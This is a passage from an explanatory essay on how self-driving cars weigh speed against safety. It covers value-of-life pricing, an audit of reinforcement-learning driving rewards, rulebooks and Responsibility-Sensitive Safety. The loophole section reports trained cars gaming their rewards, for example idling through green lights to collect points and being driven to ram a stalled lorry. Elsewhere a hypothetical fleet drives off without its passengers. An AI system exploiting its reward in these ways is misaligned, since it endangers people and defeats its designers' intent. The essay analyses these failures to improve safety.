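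A safer car would also go faster under this formula. If an automated driving system halved the risk of death at every speed, the cheapest speed would rise from 75 to 86 km/h, and deaths per kilometre would fall by only 13 per cent. Passengers would get most of the safety gain as shorter trips. A legal speed limit below 86 km/h would prevent some of this increase in speed, which is one reason not to set the speed by the formula alone.

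The cheapest speed depends most on the reference speed. If the average death rate applies to traffic moving at 60 km/h instead of 80, the cheapest speed drops to 60 km/h. Other inputs change it less. With the average US load of 1.52 people in the car, it is 82 km/h. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists a higher federal value of $28.20 an hour for personal travel between cities, which gives 79 km/h for one passenger. Replacing the fourth power with the exponents of 3.0 and 5.5 from Elvik's two reviews gives 79 and 73 km/h. The death rate also averages over motorways, where few people walk, and city streets, where many do, so a real planner would need a separate estimate for each road.

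The formula leaves out injuries, fuel and pollution, and van Benthem's results suggest that including them would lower the best speed. His results also depend heavily on the value of time. When he valued time at the full after-tax wage, the VSL at which the higher limit was worthwhile for society was $0.9 million. Under federal guidelines, which value personal travel time at about 60 per cent of the wage, it fell to $0.08 million.

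### Scoring a drive in money

Most driving objectives have no such units. PDM-Closed, for example, gives progress a weight of 5 and comfort a weight of 2, and nothing outside its formula shows whether those weights are right. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every item in money. A drive's score would then be the expected change in net profit, summed over everyone the drive affects, including pedestrians and people who live near the road. Lost time, fuel, wear and risk of death would all be in dollars, so the car could add them without weights. Where an outcome has no market price, engineers would use what people are willing to pay for it. For deaths, Knox and colleagues point to the VSL.

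The US regulator of trucks and buses, FMCSA, puts money values on crashes, injuries and deaths when it assesses new rules, and explains its method in *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025). But Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had used a financial objective to train a self-driving car.

A bad objective is easier to recognise when it is converted into money. *Navigating occluded intersections with autonomous vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, a simulation study, uses a reward that Knox and colleagues reprint. The simulated car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a collision. Apart from a bonus for arriving and a discount on later rewards, a collision therefore counts the same as 200 seconds of delay, which is worth $1.21 for one passenger at $21.80 an hour. An engineer could miss the problem with a 10-point penalty but would hardly approve a price of $1.21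 for a crash.

The official prices are far stricter in an emergency than people might expect. Suppose a car can save its passenger five seconds by not slowing down behind a cyclist. With a VSL of $13.7 million, those seconds are worth three cents and justify an added chance of death of at most one in 450 million. No car can measure a risk that small as it passes a cyclist, so it would slow down for any detectable danger of killing someone. Under the money objective, a car trades safety for time mostly in ordinary cruising, where each kilometre adds a tiny risk and the risks accumulate over billions of kilometres.

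Knox and colleagues acknowledge that several items are hard to price. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, a day in court or time in prison, and it also uses police and court resources. The value of arriving depends on why the passenger is travelling. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses much more from a delay than someone going there for a snack, and the car usually can't tell the difference. Knox and colleagues suggest that passengers could choose to tell the car when a trip is highly consequential. Such a message would raise w in the formula above. If sending it were free, many passengers would have a reason to exaggerate.

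Even with a common unit, someone also has to decide whose gains and losses the car should add together before the sum means anything.

### When one person's time buys another person's risk

The people in the VSL example pay to reduce their own risk, whereas a passenger who asks for speed saves her own time but also raises the risk for others. Pedestrians and cyclists made up 21 per cent of US road deaths in 2025, according to TRIP. If a passenger in the worked example bore a fifth of the risk and ignored the rest, her cheapest speed would be 104 km/h instead of 75, and 3.6 times as many people would die per kilometre.

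van Benthem measured a gap of this kind. He split the cost of each crash between the driver and everyone else, counting a pedestrian's death as wholly someone else's loss and dividing a crash between several vehicles equally among their drivers. A driver who considered only private costs gained from going faster with any VSL up to $6.0 million. For society, the limit was $0.9–2.0 million. Much of that gap comes from pollution, so it overstates the difference for an electric car, but the part that comes from crashes remains. A car that scores only its passenger's gains and losses would therefore choose too high a speed even if it used the official VSL.

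The objection is weaker for a public speed limit than for a single passenger's request. Most people are sometimes in a car and sometimes on foot, so over the years they both gain and lose from the same limit. The passenger who makes a request gets all of the benefit today, while the pedestrian she passes may never ride in such a car. Whether he should have extra protection is a question of how to divide risk fairly, which a VSL alone cannot settle.

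Income makes the problem worse, because richer people will pay more for safety. The US Department of Transportation's 2008 guidance assumed that the VSL rises by 0.55 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income. If a car applied that to the people around it, then in a district where incomes were half the national average it would value a death 32 per cent lower, raise its speed from 75 to 81 km/h, and make deaths 36 per cent more likely per kilometre. Few people would defend a car that drove faster in poorer districts. The department avoids this by using one national figure for everyone, whatever their age or income.

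To treat people equally, a car would need a standard value of time as well as a single VSL, because its speed depends on both. The US Department of Transportation bases its value of travel time on a percentage of hourly income, averaged over large groups. A taxi company could value each customer's time more precisely, because it can see what each one pays to arrive sooner. If it valued the time of a rider with twice the average income at twice the average rate, her car would travel at 86 km/h and cause 74 per cent more deaths per kilometre, even with the same VSL for everyone.

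The official figure also comes from studies of people who consented to a risk. These studies measure the extra pay workers demand before they accept a dangerous job. The worker has some idea of the danger, receives the money and can refuse the job. A pedestrian who meets a hurried passenger's car receives nothing and has no chance to refuse. The studies show what people charge for a risk they take on themselves. Concluding that a passenger may impose the same risk on them, if the passenger would be willing to pay that much, requires a further argument.

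Voting partly fills the gap. Residents elect the governments that set speed limits, and Ashenfelter and Greenstone read the 1987 decisions as the choice of a typical driver and voter. That gives a car some authority to drive at a speed the public has accepted for that road, but it does not let a passenger buy more speed, since nobody voted on the value of her time. Even the public choice was imperfect. Van Benthem notes that city residents could benefit from faster rural motorways without breathing the fumes, and that much of the evidence on pollution and health did not exist in 1987.

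### Does every speed put a price on life?

A common reply to people who reject this exercise because they hold that life has no price is that every speed above zero implies one. If a death were infinitely bad, no saving of time could justify even the smallest chance of causing it, and the lowest-cost speed in the formula would be zero. Even 30 km/h, which most people would call safe for a city street, implies a VSL that is very high but finite, at $1.3 billion. People who choose 30 over 20 are accepting extra risk for extra convenience.

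This is a good reply to anyone who claims that their car makes no trade-off, but it does much less to justify the official figure. People accept some risk to get around, but that does not mean that $13.7 million is the right price, or that one price must apply to every road and every victim. Someone could accept the small risk of ordinary traffic and still refuse to add any risk to a pedestrian so that one passenger can get to an appointment. Their choices would imply different prices in different places. This is inconsistent only if all risks of equal size are morally alike, and the points about consent and fairness are reasons to think they are not.

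An implied price also need not be anyone's real valuation. The figures in the table depend on what an hour is worth and on how risk rises with speed. A city that sets a limit of 50 km/h because its neighbours did so has not put a price on life, and a driver who underestimates the danger of 120 km/h may value life as highly as anyone. The calculation is still useful to the engineers of a self-driving car, because they choose the numbers deliberately and can check what price they imply. If their car drives a hurried passenger at 119 km/h on the road in the example, that speed implies a price of $1.4 million per life at the ordinary value of time, a tenth of the price the government uses.

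## How do badly written objectives make a car dangerous?

A planner like PDM-Closed uses its objective function to choose among paths whose speed and direction engineers have already limited. Reinforcement learning depends far more on the objective, because the program starts with no driving skill and has no other guide to good driving. It tries out actions in a simulator, gets points from a reward function, and adjusts itself to get more, so a mistake in the reward function can train it to drive badly.

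### An audit of 19 driving rewards

Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, all from 2017 to 2020, so their results describe the research of that period. They studied ten in detail. Only one fully described its task, and Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details of the other nine from the researchers who wrote them.

Their simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine gave more points to the car that crashed. The table shows four of the nine, with scores from Knox and colleagues' appendix. Each reward has its own scale, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

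| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated town (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Junction with crossing traffic (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Crowd of pedestrians (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(The appendix prints −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, which omits the effect of speed. The results it goes on to give match −2,342.)

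The town reward came with CARLA, an open-source simulator that many later studies use. The reward gives one point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for a total wreck, so a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress offsets wrecking the car. The penalty for straying fully into another lane is 2 points, 100,000 times the penalty for a wreck.

One of the seven failing rewards came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it. They also counted all points at full value, whereas nearly all the studies gave later points less weight during training. Giving later points less weight would not fix the CARLA reward, because its penalty for a wreck is close to zero whenever the wreck happens.

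### How many crashes a reward tolerates

The junction and crowd rewards pass this test, but a real car rarely has to choose between a certain crash and staying parked. It has to decide whether a small chance of crashing is acceptable. Knox and colleagues therefore worked out how often a car could crash before each reward favoured not driving at all. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds and G is the total score of a drive, driving and staying parked are equally good when

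G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose that staying parked scores 0, a successful trip scores 1, and a trip that ends in a crash scores −R. Then

0 = p − (1 − p) × R, so p/(1 − p) = R

At this break-even point, the car completes R trips for every crash. The trip with the crash adds half a trip length, so the reward allows one crash per (R + 0.5) trip lengths.

Let R be the penalty for a crash divided by the reward for completing a trip. On 10-kilometre trips, a reward function with R = 1 makes driving acceptable even with a crash every 15 km. Raising that distance to 500,000 km requires an R of about 50,000. If the trip is worth $10 to the passenger, this values a crash at $500,000, which is not excessive for a crash that may injure someone.

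The two rewards that passed the first test do badly on this one. The junction reward tolerates a crash every 0.11 km, and the crowd reward tolerates one every 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the ordinary rate for that age group by 37. Even the crowd reward, the strictest of the nine, tolerates a crash rate 2,000 times as high as that estimate.

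Measuring crashes by distance makes these rewards look worse than they are, because the tasks were so short (the crowd course is only 40 metres long). But the rate per trip is also unacceptable, at one crash for every 26 trips through the crowd.

A perfect drive still earns more than a crash under these rewards, so in a simulator where perfect driving is possible, a learner that becomes good enough will stop crashing. On a real road the chance of a crash never reaches zero, and the reward determines how much extra risk the car will take to save time. Suppose hurrying raises the reward for a successful trip by 1 per cent. That justifies an extra crash risk of up to 1 in 200 with R = 1, and up to about 1 in 5 million with R = 50,000.

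### Points for the wrong behaviour

A car that starts out driving at random would hardly ever earn a reward given only for reaching its destination. Designers therefore add points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, which is called reward shaping. At least 13 of the 19 publications used it. One reward penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. The racing study rewarded cars for staying near the middle of the track, and its researchers reported that the cars stayed there even where another line would have been faster.

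Safer methods of shaping exist. One of them assigns a value to every position and pays the car only for the change in value as it moves:

bonus = value of new position − value of old position

A car gains points as it drives towards its destination and loses them if it drives back, so it can't raise its score by going round in circles. These bonuses also leave the ranking of complete driving strategies unchanged. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight of the shaped rewards, and none of the eight papers discussed such a guarantee.

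Designers often reward speed because fast cars usually make progress. In a 2019 motorway study, which Knox and colleagues reprint, the car earns (v − 40)/40 points at every time step, where v is its speed between 40 and 80 km/h. It also earns 0.5 points for each overtaking manoeuvre and loses 10 for a crash. At 30 steps per second, the rate Knox and colleagues assumed, the car earns 900 points for speed over a kilometre at 60 km/h and 1,350 at 80 km/h. The 450-point difference equals 45 crash penalties. Crashes are also discouraged in another way, because a crash ends the drive and the car can earn no more points.

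Researchers still publish rewards like this. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a term equal to the car's speed divided by 80 km/h, with no adjustment for the speed limit or traffic. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that many studies used speed or distance as a stand-in for progress. Others penalised departures from a fixed target speed, usually the speed limit, whatever the traffic or weather. None of the reviewed studies strictly enforced the speed limit.

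### Loopholes

A loophole is a way to earn points without doing what the designer wanted. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Roach, a widely used system for training simulated cars. Roach rewards the car for driving at the right speed, which at a red light is zero. Traffic lights in the CARLA simulator stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so some cars learned to sit through the green and collect easy points during the next red. Most eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights, presumably because this made them more likely to catch the red.

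Other loopholes are dangerous. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the road. A person would wait, but the roundabout reward in the table deducts a point for every second that passes. A collision deducts 10 points, plus one if the car leaves its lane, and ends the drive. After 11 seconds of waiting, the car has lost as many points as it would by driving into the lorry. Raising the collision penalty only postpones that moment, unless the drive has a time limit or the car stops losing points for waiting.

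Knox and colleagues suggest checking suspicious behaviour by using the reward function to score the drive as it happened, and again with the bad behaviour removed. If the original drive scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole. They found no spectacular loopholes in the papers they audited, perhaps because the original researchers had already fixed them.

### What the formula leaves out

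A car has no incentive to account for anything its reward omits. Each of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail omitted at least one item on their list, such as fuel or the passengers' experience. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues identified nine publications that ignored comfort. The passenger in Tegmark's story vomits because of such an omission.

Many reward functions also give the same penalty for every crash, however severe. According to the review, this makes a gentle bump count as much as a high-speed collision with a pedestrian. A car that can't avoid hitting someone then gets no higher reward for braking first.

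The crowd reward is better in this respect, because its penalty for a collision is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), with v in metres per second. The penalty is 4.3 times as large at 50 km/h as at 24 km/h, which is close to the roughly fivefold rise in the risk of serious or fatal injury in Monfort and Mueller's pedestrian data. But the risk of death alone rises about 25-fold between those speeds, so a penalty based on the square of speed still gives too little weight to deaths.

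Counting something twice can also distort a reward. If a formula has one penalty for collisions and another for repair bills, it counts damage to the car twice and injury to a pedestrian once.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards. All eight wrote a first version, trained a car with it, looked at how the car drove, and changed the reward until they were satisfied.

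A reward tuned this way can work well where the team tested it but badly elsewhere. Suppose a team raises the collision penalty until the car stops hitting things in a simulated town with little traffic. The penalty is then just large enough for light traffic. In a crowded city, where each metre of progress carries more risk, the same penalty may be too small to stop the car from forcing its way through.

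Knox and colleagues still accept trial and error in two cases. Designers can use it to tune shaping bonuses, as long as they keep those separate from the true reward, which defines good driving. They can also change the true reward when watching the car teaches them something new about what they want from it. But when a car drives badly because its learning method is weak, changing the true reward hides the problem.

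*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a more systematic check, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of drives agrees with a person's. The check would expose a reward that ranks a crash above a parked car, but it depends on people reporting their preferences accurately.

### Why designers keep crash penalties small

Small crash penalties are useful because they keep a new learner from settling on staying parked. Suppose the learner crashes on nine trips out of ten. Then p/(1 − p) is one ninth, so driving scores better than staying parked only if R is below one ninth. If R were 50,000, the learner would score best by never moving.

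*DriveMind* (2025) describes cars that were trained with a penalty for collisions and no reward for driving, and ended up barely moving. A reward that gave points for progress but had large safety penalties produced comfortable, overcautious driving. Jaeger and colleagues kept their collision penalty at 1 point, compared with 100 points for completing the route, so that a car early in training would not lose points by starting to drive.

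Knox and colleagues reply that a penalty suited to a beginner is far too lenient for the driver it becomes. In the example, R must be below one ninth for the beginner, but requiring 500,000 km between crashes takes an R about 450,000 times as large. They argue that the true reward defines the task, so it should not depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting with a program that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

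This reply is convincing, since crashes in a simulator hurt nobody and leniency there does no harm if it ends before the car reaches a road. But Knox and colleagues proposed the method without testing it, and left it to others to show that cars can learn under a strict reward. The crowd study is somewhat encouraging, because its car learned to drive despite the heavy penalty, with help from a planner that searched ahead for good moves.

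### The risk-aware reward of 2025

In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues tried to repair several of these flaws at once. A reward that penalises only collisions gives the same score to a near miss as to passing at a safe distance, so their main change was to take away points for danger before a crash happens.

The new reward puts its items on a common scale from 0 to 1 and gives less important ones smaller weights. Progress and risk each have a weight of 1, driving style (keeping to the lane and a target speed) has 0.25, and comfort has 0.0625. The car loses a point for each step in which it breaks a traffic rule. It is not penalized for running out of time, which removes one reason to ram an obstacle instead of waiting.

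The risk item surrounds every nearby vehicle and obstacle with two elliptical zones, and the car loses more points the deeper it goes into them. One zone has a fixed size. The size of the other depends on speed and is calculated for a worst case, in which the car accelerates for 0.3 seconds before braking moderately, while any vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. With the published settings, the speed-dependent zone around a stationary obstacle extends about 4 metres towards a car approaching at 11 km/h, and nearly 10 metres at 22 km/h, the car's top speed. Driving faster therefore loses the car points well before any impact. For vehicles on crossing paths, the reward uses the time to collision instead of the speed-dependent zone.

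Abouelazm and colleagues tested the reward in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights. The table compares a car trained on the full reward to one trained without the risk item.

| Traffic density | Collisions, without → with | Success, without → with | Left the road, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.5% → 19.6% | 64.0% → 73.1% | 0.2% → 7.3% |
| 75% | 53.9% → 30.5% | 45.5% → 60.6% | 0.1% → 8.9% |
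| 100% | 62.7% → 38.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% | 0.0% → 12.8% |

Penalising danger early cut collisions by an average of 21 percentage points, or about two fifths, and hardly changed the car's average speed. However, the car still crashed in 20 to 39 per cent of its drives, depending on the traffic, and left the road much more often than before, apparently to keep its distance from other vehicles. The tests compared the full reward with reduced versions of it, not with rewards from other research groups, and the traffic included no pedestrians.

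The new reward also fails the audit's test. A good arrival earns 50 points, while a collision loses between 25 points near standstill and 50 at top speed. If we ignore the points collected along the way, R is therefore at most 1, and the reward allows a crash every 1.5 trips. Leaving the road always loses 50 points, so a slow collision with another vehicle scores better than running onto an empty verge.

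### Other repairs up to 2026

A common repair now is to penalize faster crashes more heavily. *CRAFT* (2026) increases its penalty with the speed of the first impact. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) uses a penalty of C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second, so the penalty for a crash at 50 km/h is 2.4 times that for one near standstill. Sisask et al. draw C at random between 0 and 1 for each simulated car to create traffic with many kinds of driver. The car's network receives C as an input, so whoever sets C can make the same trained network more careful or more reckless.

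*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) caps the points for progress, so the car gains nothing by exceeding the speed limit. It also scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds, and a collision replaces all the progress points for its stretch with −5. Within one stretch, crashing therefore always scores lower than standing still. But the car keeps its points from earlier stretches, so a long drive with a crash could still score higher than staying parked.

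Jaeger and colleagues simplified the reward instead. Their car earns points only for the share of the route it completes, and it earns fewer while it breaks lesser rules such as the speed limit. A collision ends the drive. The whole route is worth 100 points, so the car can't collect points forever by waiting at a traffic light. On a CARLA test, the car scored 64 and Roach scored 22, but a planner with hand-written rules scored 73.

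This reward also fails the audit's first test, because a car that crashes halfway gets 49 points and a parked car gets none. A reward can evidently fail the test and still produce better drivers than its rivals. Most of the deterrent comes from the points the car can no longer earn after a crash, which shrink in number as the drive goes on. A crash at the start of the route loses the car 101 points in all, but a crash with 1 per cent of the route left loses it only 2, even though a pedestrian there is just as easily hurt.

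Some recent rewards give more weight to the people a car might hit. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. But arriving safely earns 25, so R is only 0.6 even for a pedestrian. Ignoring its smaller terms for speed and progress, this reward would favour driving over staying parked even if the car hit a pedestrian on six trips out of ten. As the title suggests, the method also controls risk outside the reward, so the car won't necessarily drive that badly.

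*A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach, with a separate guard that overrides risky actions. Such a guard can make up for a poor reward, but the car's safety then depends on the guard.

Rewards now treat speed and near misses more sensibly than those in the audit did, but the ratio of crash penalty to success reward has improved much less. For a car that makes 10 km trips and should drive 500,000 km between crashes, the ratio is at least about 50,000 times too small in the recent examples where both numbers are stated. In the reward that Jaeger and colleagues used, it is about 5 million times too small.

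### Do cars on the road share these flaws?

There is no public evidence showing whether or not deployed cars have objectives like these. The audit and the later reviews cover research papers, and most of that research was done in simulators. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator, and lists safety guarantees and the move from simulation to real roads among the unsolved problems. Waymo's and Aurora's descriptions of their planners don't include any weights.

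Some of these flaws can also occur outside reinforcement learning. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues say that the same weaknesses affect the objective functions of conventional planners. For example, the nuPlan competition's grading formula gives a score of zero both to a car that barely moves and to one that runs over a pedestrian, so under this formula any chance of completing the drive, however small, is better than staying parked.

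Learning the reward from human drivers, as Aurora largely does, avoids hand-picked weights. But Knox and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to check a learned reward without already knowing the right one. Their tests could still catch some errors.

Deployed cars also have protections that the audited programs lacked. Waymo's validation layer and Aurora's fixed rules can stop a bad score from leading to a bad manoeuvre. A company would notice on the first day if its cars crashed every kilometre, as the strictest audited reward would allow. But if its crash penalty were ten times too small, its cars might just pass parked cars slightly faster, and the company could drive millions of kilometres before the extra injuries showed up in its records.

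## How can a car be kept from trading safety for speed?

A better reward makes a car more careful, but a planner that adds its goals together will still accept some danger if doing so saves enough time. Engineers can limit this by changing how the car combines its goals. The main ways to combine them are a weighted sum, hard constraints, a cap on the probability of harm, and a priority ordering.

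### Four ways to choose a path

Suppose a delivery van blocks the car's lane on a two-way street with a solid centre line. The planner has three options, and all the numbers are invented.

| Path | Delay | Chance of a collision | Time over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 60 s | 1 in a million | 0 s |
| Let oncoming traffic clear, then pass slowly | 20 s | 2 in a million | 4 s |
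| Pull out at once, ahead of an oncoming car | 0 s | 20 in a million | 3 s |

A weighted sum converts each objective into penalty points. If the planner adds one point per second of delay, one point per one-in-a-million chance of a collision, and two points per second over the line, then waiting gets 61 points, passing slowly gets 30, and pulling out gets 26, so the car pulls out.

A hard constraint is a condition that every chosen path must meet, whatever the car would gain by breaking it. For example, if the car may never cross a solid line and a van is parked in its lane, it has to wait until the van moves, however long that takes.

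A planner with a cap on the probability of harm discards every path that exceeds it and takes the quickest of the rest. With a cap of 5 in a million, the car can't pull out immediately, so it passes slowly.

In a priority ordering, a lower goal is used only to choose between paths that tie on every higher goal. If avoiding collisions comes first, the law second and delay third, the car waits, even for an hour, because the risk of a collision is 1 in a million if it waits and 2 in a million if it doesn't.

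| Method | Path chosen |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Pull out at once |
| Hard constraint on the centre line | Wait |
| Cap of 5 in a million, then least delay | Pass slowly |
| Collisions, then law, then delay | Wait |

Under the weighted sum, a passenger can make the car drive dangerously by asking it to hurry. The weights make one collision as bad as a million seconds of delay, which is worth about $6,000 at the federal rate for one passenger's time. If engineers double the collision weight, the car passes slowly, but it pulls out again if the passenger's request then doubles the weight on delay. Under the other three methods, the same request changes nothing unless it can also move the cap or reorder the goals.

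A weighted sum also leaves out any goal the engineers forgot, however well they balance the rest. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) imagines a fleet that learns from a reward for safety, legal speed and smoothness, but not for carrying passengers. One day all the cars stop. After the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive off empty at the speed limit.

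The cap relies on an estimate that is hard to check. If the true chance of a collision is 5 in a million, a company that watched 200,000 such manoeuvres would still have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no collision. Small risks also add up. A car that took the maximum allowed risk 100 times per trip would crash about once in 2,000 trips, so engineers need to limit the risk of the whole trip as well as each manoeuvre.

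None of these methods considers who bears the risk, although some research planners divide it among the people affected.

### Rulebooks

The best-known priority ordering for cars is the rulebook. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed it at the self-driving company nuTonomy and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function that scores how badly an outcome breaks it, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the number of seconds spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess in km/h. Ten seconds at 50 km/h would then score 50, and four seconds at 55 km/h would score 40.

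Censi and colleagues suggest measuring how bad a collision is by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone still does better by this measure if it brakes first.

The rulebook ranks these rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less badly. Two rules can also have equal rank, in which case engineers may combine them in a weighted sum. If two rules are not ranked relative to each other, the choice is left to the manufacturer. nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen groups, with human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom.

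Hard constraints can leave a planner with no permitted path, whereas a rulebook always lets it choose one. Suppose an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop, and the only way round it crosses a solid line. If "never collide" and "never cross the line" are both hard constraints, the planner has no option left. If a rulebook ranks avoiding collisions above obeying lane markings, the planner takes the car over the line. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, likewise requires a car to leave its lane to avoid a crash, provided it doesn't cause another.

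The order of the rules can greatly affect what a car does. Censi and colleagues tested a planner that was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two slow oncoming vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one of them in the car's own lane. The planner could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority over avoiding others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, at a higher speed than if it had swerved. Censi and colleagues argue that such priorities should be set by national rules after public debate, not by engineers.

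One ordering of rules may not suit every road. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark that scores simulated driving with rulebooks, offers its ordering of rule groups only as a reference, because different driving contexts need different priorities.

### When a tiny safety gain outweighs any delay

The car behind the van waits because of a one-in-a-million difference in risk, which is smaller than any planner could reliably estimate. Two paths hardly ever have exactly the same risk, so in a strict ranking the top rule almost always determines the choice, and progress and comfort have almost no effect.

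Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, proposes a repair that gives each rule its own threshold:

excess risk = max(risk − threshold, 0)

All paths below a rule's threshold score zero on that rule, so they tie and the planner compares them on the next rule. In the van example, suppose the thresholds are 5 in a million for collisions and 5 seconds for crossing the line. Waiting and passing slowly tie on both rules, so the planner compares their delays and chooses to pass slowly. If no path meets a threshold, the planner takes the one that exceeds it least, so it can still choose a path when every option is bad.

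Each rule can also have its own measure of risk. An average can hide rare disasters. For example, a path that certainly does 1 unit of harm and a path with a 1 per cent chance of doing 100 units both average 1 unit. If the planner instead averages only the worst tenth of outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk, the first path still scores 1 but the second scores 10.

A planner must choose a path within a fraction of a second, but finding the best one under several ranked thresholds is slow. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents an algorithm that can stop at any time and return the best path found so far, with a bound on how far it falls short of the optimum. The tests used an artificial benchmark and a simulated motorway merge, so they don't show whether the method is fast enough for a city street.

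Thresholds have the same weakness as PDM-Closed's time-to-collision limit, because a car trying to save time gains nothing by staying further inside them than it must. Engineers could fix this by listing collision risk again further down the ranking and weighing it against delay there. The car would then reduce risk further when doing so adds little delay, and the threshold would still limit how much risk it could accept to save time.

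### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Estimating a probability of one in a million is hard, so some engineers prefer constraints based on distances and speeds. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed the best-known set, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), at Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS states five common-sense rules mathematically: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

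The rule for following another car assumes a bad case. The car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond and may even be speeding up during it, then brakes less hard than the one in front. The smallest safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the highest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at b or harder, and the front car at no more than B. The table works this out for two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s² by the car in front.

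| Term | Meaning | b = 4 m/s² | b = 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| vᵣρ | Distance covered while responding | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance if speeding up | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) | Rear car's braking distance, from 21 m/s | 55.1 m | 36.8 m |
| v_f²/(2B) | Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| d | Smallest safe gap | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |

When the gap falls below d, the car must respond within ρ seconds and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. A car that always does this can't hit the car in front, as long as the one in front never reverses or brakes harder than B. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this by induction, from one safe moment to the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the rules for cars travelling the same way and for cars meeting head-on in one lane.

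The safe gap increases with speed. With b = 6, it grows from 22 to 39 metres when both cars speed up from 20 to 30 m/s. A passenger in a hurry therefore can't make the car follow more closely unless the request changes the formula's parameters.

But the protection the formula gives depends on those numbers. Raising the assumed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² almost halves the gap, to 22 metres. A car that keeps this gap but can brake at only 4 m/s², perhaps because of worn tyres, could hit the stopped car in front at 44 km/h. A very cautious assumption, that the car ahead might stop instantly, gives a safe gap of 65 metres with b = 4, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it would not allow traffic to flow normally. They want regulators to set the values. The standard IEEE 2846 lists the kinds of assumption that a model like this needs, but does not set their values.

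### People the car can't see

A parked van can hide a child, and a building can hide a car approaching a junction. A self-driving car could hardly move if it assumed that something might come out of every hidden spot at any speed. In the earlier braking example, the computer-driven car can stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 13.5 metres ahead if it is doing no more than 45 km/h. The safe speed drops to 25 km/h when the van is 5 metres away and 15 km/h at 2 metres. A car that kept to these speeds would have to drive slowly the whole way down a street lined with parked cars.

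RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden road users behave reasonably. At a blind junction, it may assume that no hidden car is exceeding a set speed, but it must approach slowly enough to be safe if one is travelling at that speed. When it follows a vehicle that blocks its view, it may assume that vehicle is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front. Near a parked car, it may assume that a hidden pedestrian won't suddenly step out.

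The last of these assumptions is hard to accept on a street where children play. It lets the car keep its speed, and the child bears the consequences if it is wrong. But RSS allows the assumed limits to vary with place and conditions, so a regulator could require cars to expect a running child near a school. Cars would then have to slow down beside parked vehicles there. Passengers would lose some time, but only on the streets where the danger is greatest.

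### When other drivers break the assumptions

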